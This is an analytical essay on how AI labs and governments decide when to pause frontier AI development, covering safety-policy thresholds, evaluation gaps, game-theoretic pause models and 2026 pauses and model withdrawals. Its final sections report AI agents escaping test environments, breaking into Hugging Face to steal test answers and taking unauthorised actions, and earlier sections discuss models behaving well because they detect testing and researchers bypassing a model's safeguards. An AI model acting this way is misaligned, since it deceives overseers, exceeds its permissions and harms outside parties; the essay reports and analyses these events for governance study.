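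OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made their commitments partly conditional on what other developers do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and whether Google DeepMind adopts its own measures depends partly on whether others adopt similar ones. The promised actions are therefore least certain in a close race, when a pause is hardest to agree on.

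The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updates don't necessarily weaken thresholds, and a company that finds a badly worded one should fix it. But outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that the company can rewrite as its models approach it.

### How a lab decides that it has not crossed a threshold

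In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to establish that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of most tests meant to measure this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 45%.

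Five people gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR (2026) noted in its summary of the review that one of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's original report counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it pointed out that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, any such bias would be towards missing a real risk rather than raising a false alarm.

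METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. That public record is good evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, but it arrives too late to be a trigger, because a lab has to decide whether to release a model before such a record exists.

METR also thought full automation was too late a threshold. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. METR suggested watching leading indicators instead, such as how efficient algorithms are becoming and how much a lab spends on different inputs to research. A survey could also offer "below 1%" as a possible answer.

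By autumn, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*, Anthropic had warned in an amended S-1, which an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic had by then let METR examine much more of its private data. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster.

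### Whether the tests would notice misalignment

Tests for misalignment are less reliable than tests for capability. A model that cannot do a task will fail the test, but a misaligned model may behave well because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

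A trigger based on alignment tests might not fire as the danger grew. Current models are reassuring because their capabilities are limited, but those capabilities are growing quickly, so a lab would do better to tie its trigger to capability. Once a model could cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned, the lab would stop unless it had strong evidence that the model was aligned. This reverses the burden of proof and would probably cause more false alarms, since the lab would also stop many aligned models.

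The review was light and based only on the internal version of the risk report, so it is better evidence of gaps in Anthropic's argument than of how dangerous the models are. Anthropic lists similar limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks the field lacks settled methods. She finds it hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests show anything more than that training taught the models to do well on such tests. She also finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more capable. A trigger with a six-month lead time requires such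 a limit. Cotra proposes that labs and outside investigators publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves and companies can copy what works.

### Training compute as a signpost

Regulators have often used the amount of computing power used to train a model as a signpost. It is easy to define, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

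That threshold may now miss many of the models it was designed for. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and says outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models took.

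A fixed limit on computing power allows more capability every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years from now would match one trained with 10^26 today. A regulator could lower the limit each year to compensate, but it would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and labs tend to keep that secret.

backslashN saw this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on counting chips. *AI 2040: Plan A* lets researchers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors are watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If 10^26 operations or fewer are enough for a frontier model, many more clusters need watching. A reply narrowed the claim, noting that Kaplan wrote about "most" Claude models and that the strongest ones may have used more. Computing power also still matters a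 great deal. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a lab needs it to run experiments and thousands of copies of a model as well as to train one. It remains a reasonable guide to which organisations could build a dangerous system, though a poor guide to whether they have built one.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as an alternative. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Each lab would commit not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This trigger is more complete than those in most frontier safety policies because it specifies the signpost, the action and the condition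 for continuing. Unlike a limit on computing power, it also accounts for better algorithms.

But loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss alone would have missed the arrival of models that reason step by step.

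A limit on loss could make this worse. Labs that reached it would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Loss figures are also hard to compare between labs because they depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens. These are good reasons not to use loss alone, but a lab could add a second limit on what the finished model can do and stop at whichever it reached first.

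Measures of finished models have problems too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Anthropic's scores on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimates from the graph that the score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. But the estimated speedup depends on where the analyst splits the data. Growth became 1.9 times as fast if the split is at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it is one model later. If a measure that had been doubling every four months sped up by these amounts, the trigger formula would require a lab that needs six months to respond to act at 14% of the danger level in the first case and 1% in the second.

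Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes three measures of what happens inside a lab: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first could warn of a change in the speed of development before it appears in any model's scores. The second could show whether oversight is falling behind. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company, which could also help outsiders notice changes sooner.

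### Lead times in the US bills

A government can't use a response until a legislature passes it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, but they would intervene at different stages.

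| Bill | Who tests | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before a model's release or its use inside the company |

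The stage at which a model is checked matters because a lab may use it for months before releasing it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does all its damage inside OpenBrain, so a check just before public release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would catch such a model earlier. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research.

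The drawback is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold. If the president signed the bill at the start of 2027, most of its measures would start in mid-2028. The vote in *AI 2027* would take place around then if events moved at the slower pace its authors now estimate.

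The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If an order took effect within two weeks, the trigger formula would allow the Secretary to wait until the measure had reached 92% of the danger level. But the Secretary would need to know the danger level and when a model was near it. If the provision for evaluators inside the companies started only after 18 months, the government would have to rely until then on what labs chose to disclose, or on an incident that had already happened.

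An administration can sometimes move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors who start in January could help the government notice a dangerous model well before the SAFE AI Act's evaluators arrived, if the companies let them see the evidence and report it.

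## How other actors' responses change the value of a choice

The pause example gives pausing the same score whatever other labs do. In a race, the score depends on whether rivals pause too, carry on or speed up, and a choice that looks powerful may achieve very little once they respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to estimate how much the choice would still achieve.

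### A pause with two labs

Suppose two equally capable labs are racing to build a very powerful AI system. The winner scores 100 and the loser 40, unless there is a catastrophe, in which case both score 0. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both labs pause for a year of safety research, and 40% otherwise. A lab that pauses alone is certain to lose the race.

If both continue, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.6 × 70 = 42. If both pause, each can expect 0.8 × 70 = 56. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 × 40 = 24 and its rival gets 0.6 × 100 = 60. The table gives the first lab's score, then the second's.

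| | Second lab continues | Second lab pauses |
|---|---|---|
| First lab continues | 42, 42 | 60, 24 |
| First lab pauses | 24, 60 | 56, 56 |

Each lab scores higher by continuing, whether the other continues (42 against 24) or pauses (60 against 56). Both therefore continue and score 42, though both would prefer the 56 they could get by pausing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Pausing alone loses a lab 18 points and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 40%, so it has no benefit even for someone who doesn't care which lab wins.

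Verification can change this. Suppose the labs agree to pause, inspect each other, and resume as soon as they catch any cheating. If inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheating lab before it gains a lead, cheating is worth 42d + 60(1 − d) = 60 − 18d. This is less than 56 if d is above 22%, so inspections can miss most cheating and still deter it. Slower inspections have to catch more. If a cheating lab already had a 70% chance of winning when it was caught, it would still score 49, and inspectors would have to catch at least 37% of cheating labs.

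The first lab could also promise to pause if the second does. If the second lab believes this, it expects 56 from pausing and 42 from not pausing, so it pauses. But the first lab can then gain 4 points by breaking its promise, so the second lab has reason to believe the promise only if breaking it would bring a penalty of more than 4 points.

### Anthropic's argument and its critics

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues against one lab pausing alone. A lab could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which lab is in front, and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Lawfare agreed that a single lab's pause would accomplish little.

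Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement to pause would have to cover well-resourced labs in several countries and specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks this would be harder to police than most arms control, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a lab that cheats might take the lead.

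Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objects that Anthropic asked only for the option to pause, in deliberately vague language. ControlAI is right about what Anthropic asked for. Because Anthropic did not define "near the frontier" or "verifiable", it can always decide that its conditions for pausing have not been met. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, which gives rivals another reason to doubt that it would pause.

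Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His critics think a company in Anthropic's position should stop now. In autumn 2026 they argued with Scott Alexander about a strategy called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander's first choice, as quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he would rather the careful companies stayed ahead and used their lead for safety work. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

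Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback amounts to the nationalist case for racing, since both say the good side should accelerate before the bad side becomes dangerous. The two-lab game supports this objection, because if each lab believes it is the careful one, each has a further reason to continue.

Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a more limited unilateral pause. A lab stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if other labs do not follow. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

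In the two-lab game, the first lab can give its rival a reason to pause too by putting a time limit on its own pause. Suppose the first lab resumes soon enough to keep a one in three chance of winning. If the rival doesn't follow, the first lab scores 36, compared with 24 under an open-ended pause, and the rival scores 48 instead of 60. A joint pause is worth 56 to the rival, so it now does better to follow. The first lab should try a time-limited pause if it thinks the chance of being followed is above 30%, whereas an open-ended pause would need a chance above 56%. The rival also has to believe that the first lab will resume, and inspectors still have to prevent cheating once both have paused.

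Irving argues that promising to pause only if others do is no easier for a lab than promising to pause unconditionally, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies rarely do. Every lab might also make the same promise and wait for another to go first.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) applies similar reasoning to China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

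Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), suggested a rule that labs could try if they say they want to slow AI down, which he doesn't want himself. Under this rule, the lab with the best model would let everyone else use it but not use it for its own frontier research. But a rival could use the model to build a better one and take the lead, so the rule would work only if each new leader also accepted it.

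The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubts that even a joint pause would work, because governments that detected cheating could not force a powerful country to stop. In the two-lab game, nobody has to force a cheating lab to stop, because the other lab responds by resuming development. This response works only while the other lab can still catch up.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

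Labs also disagree about how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this disagreement makes cooperation harder, and cites an experiment on climate change as evidence.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in anonymous groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that no one would end up in debt.

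Players first announced a group target and a personal pledge, neither of them binding. After seeing everyone's announcements, each player made one contribution. In one version of the game, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after the players had contributed. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
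|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None for certain, and 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory had predicted. Suppose the other nine players give enough that the tenth can bring the group to the top of the range. The tenth player's last chip costs €1 and pays back €0.05, a net cost of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, that chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the player should give it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so the player should keep it. Giving the last chip is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

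The players would have been better off cooperating even in the widest range. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each would have ended up with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

Better information helped groups cooperate only once it was fairly precise. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 had almost no effect on whether groups avoided the loss, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 made them much more likely to avoid it. Research on where AI becomes dangerous could similarly leave the labs' behaviour unchanged until its estimates were quite precise.

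### How well the experiment fits AI

Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg report that uncertainty about the consequences has no such effect. Mengesha also attributes the collapse to players' doubts about what others will do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, once the threshold's location is uncertain enough, players would hold back even if they were sure that everyone else would give a full share. The students in their experiment had seen each other's pledges, yet 82% gave less than they had promised when the range of possible thresholds was widest. If labs are in the same position, telling each other their plans will not be enough to sustain cooperation.

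In some ways, cooperation should be harder for AI labs than for the students. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value was equally likely, but labs dispute even the probabilities. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, another experiment, found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know the probabilities. Labs also compete for a lead, while the students gained nothing by getting ahead of one another. The students' chips added up, so one player could make up for another's shortfall, but one reckless developer might cause a catastrophe however careful the rest were.

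Labs have an advantage over the students because they choose repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. They may also have much more to lose. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been a range of 158 chips, wider than any in the experiment. The theory implies that labs could cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger starts, if they all believed that the loss would be enormous compared with what they would give up by holding back. They could still fail, because a lab that expects no other lab to hold back has no reason to do so alone.

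### A registry of plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, through which organisations would tell each other in advance how they would respond to a crisis. Frontier safety policies do not cover how a lab would work with other labs, cloud companies or the government if something went wrong. The registry would work as follows:

1. An independent panel, whose members change regularly, chooses a library of scenarios. One might be a model that copies itself out of a lab but fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.
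2. Labs, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file a plan for each scenario. The plan says what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. Organisations with good plans get benefits such as lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. Those that fail to act when their own trigger is reached lose a bond or an insurance payment.
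5. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

For example, a lab's plan for the runaway model might be to ask a cloud company to shut down the machines the model is using. The cloud company's plan might be to wait for a court order, and the government's might be to leave the matter to the lab. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the model running. Comparing the plans before an emergency could reveal this problem with little effort.

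If labs resemble the students, the penalties matter most, because they change what an organisation gains by breaking its word. In the two-lab game, a bond worth more than 4 points would make the first lab's promise believable. But a real bond might have to be huge. Anthropic alone was valued at almost $1 trillion in June 2026, according to Nolan, and losing the lead could erase much of that value.

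Companies also have reasons to stay vague. A lab that publishes an exact trigger gives up bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and its managers lose the freedom to change their minds. A badly chosen trigger can cause damaging false alarms. Some of the information would help attackers, so the authority would have to restrict who can read the plans. Mengesha also warns that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out or do not intend to, that companies might lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library, and that everyone might mistake a filed plan for real preparation.

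Mengesha thinks a global registry is unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and would start with one country, a pair of allies or a group of labs. A registry would need at least a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular tabletop exercises. It would probably help most in emergencies where everyone wants the same result and needs only to coordinate. It would do less for a pause, where each lab gains by breaking its promise if the others keep theirs.

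### RAND's games between the US and China

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the race between the US and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, which is played once, the two countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes competition more attractive and the situation less stable. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate arise only when Root includes the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others.

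Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if each country expects its rival to sabotage any bid for dominance, neither will make one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that the threat is not credible. In Root's simplest game, sabotage fails to keep the peace because both countries carry it out.

An earlier RAND report gives a formula for when cooperation is possible. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country chooses steady or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the extra danger. A steady country has a chance x of beating an accelerating one. A country gains by accelerating against a steady rival if:

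**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.1, the left side is 24. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, as in the two-lab game. If c is 30, a country does better to stay steady if it expects its rival to do the same, but it does better to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, because the danger is there either way and staying steady would only leave it behind. Two governments that are both very alarmed about AI could therefore still race, unless each can check what the other is doing.

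Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI might arrive in any round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose a round is a year, c is 10, and in any year without AGI, a country earns 2 points less by accelerating alone than by staying steady alongside its rival. In the year that AGI arrives, accelerating gains it 24 − 10 = 14 points. If each country has to choose one strategy and stick to it, steady development is stable as long as the yearly chance of AGI is below 12.5%.

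The model keeps that chance constant. In reality it would probably rise as AI improved, so a deal that suited both countries early on might break down as AGI came closer. A government that wants a deal to last would have to add inspections or penalties before then.

### Preparing without the rival's help

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, proposes that the US make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however fast AI develops, and to leave decision-makers as many long-term options as possible.

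The main attraction of this strategy is that the US can pursue it alone. The value of a pause depends heavily on what China does, while a well-protected data centre is useful whether China races, cooperates or cheats. Stronger defences should also reduce the temptation to strike first that makes Root's games unstable. But they do nothing about a misaligned model inside an American lab. In the two-lab game, protecting both labs from sabotage would leave the chance of catastrophe at 40%. The strategy therefore suits people who worry mainly about war between the two countries, but those more worried about losing control of AI would still need a way to slow its development.

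### Choices that have to come first

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the leaders of both labs in the two-lab game will want to pause. Without a way to verify the pause, the chance that they can carry it out might be 0.1, so the leverage of the decision to pause is 0.5 × 0.1 × 14 = 0.7 points for each lab. If verification raised that chance to 0.6, the leverage would be 4.2 points. The difference of 3.5 points should be credited to the decision to build the verification system, which was perhaps made years earlier, before anyone wanted to pause.

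That decision can't wait until the leaders are ready. Anthropic notes that past arms-control systems took decades to build and that there is much less time for AI. Even the monitoring technology in Plan A would take a year or two. A lab can do some of the preparation without a competitor's consent, such as deciding which training runs a pause would stop, where the staff would go and under what conditions it would resume training. Irving's limited pause would require all of these preparations.

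Evidence about the danger could also change the labs' incentives. If both labs learned that racing carries a 45% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%, continuing while the other paused would be worth 55 points, slightly less than the 56 from a joint pause. Each lab would then prefer to pause if it trusted the other to do the same. But pausing alone would still lose it 16.5 points, so it would need to be at least 94% sure that the other had paused. Few labs could be that sure about a competitor without inspecting it.

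## Comparing the methods with real pauses and government interventions

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. People had been imagining decisions like these for years, so the real ones can test how well the methods predict who will decide, what evidence they will use, and how much the decision will matter.

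### Judging a past decision point

Political scientists use the term critical juncture for a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some lasting outcome. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) proposes two measures of how critical such a period was. The probability jump is how much the period changed the probability of the outcome. Temporal leverage is how long the period's effects lasted, divided by how long the period itself lasted. This ratio of durations is different from leverage as defined by the formula.

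Suppose a government spends two weeks deciding whether to license AI models. Over those two weeks, the chance that labs will need licences the next year rises from 10% to 70%, a probability jump of 60 percentage points. If the licences then last ten years, or 520 weeks, temporal leverage is 520 / 2 = 260.

Both numbers may overstate the decision's effect. If an accident in the same two weeks would have raised the chance to 50% whoever was in office, the choice added only 20 percentage points. If the next government would have introduced licences two years later anyway, the choice mattered for only 104 weeks, and temporal leverage falls to 52. An analyst therefore needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the actor had chosen differently. Counterfactuals are easy to invent, so Capoccia and Kelemen limit them to options the actors had and seriously considered, and they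 change as little else as possible.

They also point out that a juncture can be critical for one outcome and unimportant for another. It can even be critical if nothing changes, provided the actors came close to choosing something else. Such cases are hard to study in AI labs, because a lab that nearly pauses and then carries on has little reason to disclose it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

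On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same new model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of cybersecurity partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could identify the same flaws. If so, the evidence had little value for a decision about Fable 5 in particular, since testing models already on the market would have produced it too. Anthropic obviously benefits from this claim, though it adds that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

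On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially stop all new releases. Officials had apparently also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted these requests.

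The government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

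The terms are public, but not why the department found them sufficient. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the department, especially on access by foreign nationals, the stated subject of the order.

The action may have had a larger effect on later releases than on these two models. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. As of October, outsiders still did not know which models it covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

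If the action caused the whole change in release policy, temporal leverage is already substantial. The controls and their aftermath lasted 19 days, and another 157 days had passed by 5 December, which gives a ratio of about 8. An analyst who counts only the three days between the release and the order gets 176 / 3, or about 59. The ratio therefore depends heavily on when the analyst thinks the juncture began and ended.

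Both figures are weaker because some kind of government review was probably coming even without the action. President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, ten days earlier. The action may have made labs more willing to accept review by showing that the government could remove a product from the market within hours, though this is an inference from the order of events.

The government's motive also has to be inferred. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were pursuing a feud with Anthropic and were not seriously alarmed by the model. The feud is well documented. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. If the commentator is right, a forecaster who tracked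 only model capabilities would have missed a main cause of the intervention.

### OpenAI's July pause

In July, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its frontier safety policy.

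OpenAI made the decision itself and explained it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the break-in, it stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It restarted other work as each part met new security standards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no start date given, while researchers used smaller runs to look for evidence that the model would be aligned.

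OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level (Fortune, 2026), but the break-in probably set off the two-week pause, rather than this threshold. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) places the pause in late July, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until 7 August. The threshold may have mattered more afterwards, since a good deal of work on Astra was still stopped on 18 August.

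Several changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning that involves tools on its stronger models, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by roughly 20%. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its frontier safety policy.

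### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an agent in another test gained limited internet access that it should not have had. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. It promised to resume only after checking that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break its own defences. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came a few hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of earlier incidents on US government websites.

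Training resumed on 1 October, at most eleven days after the incident. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had by then barred internet access, set teams of AI agents to attack its test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. These steps roughly match the condition OpenAI had announced, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition. The public learned on 23 October, three weeks later, that training had resumed.

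Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

The September incident came 33 days after OpenAI described its new controls, so the July pause had not made its test environments secure, as Kahn also concludes. But the July break-in involved hundreds of agents and the September one involved only one, as we would expect if the controls had helped. Two incidents are too few to show how much the controls helped, or whether OpenAI could have added them without pausing.

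### Anthropic's partial pause and its delayed model

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its agents had also taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, one of them run by the UK's AI Security Institute. On 1 September it revealed that it had responded with a pause of its own. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports three incidents, while *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports two.

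Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. For several weeks it also stopped training those models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. This was much narrower than a halt to all training, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and said it had paused its own tests while it added others. Later changes included much less internet access for its computing clusters and a system that blocks apparent attempts to leave a test environment.

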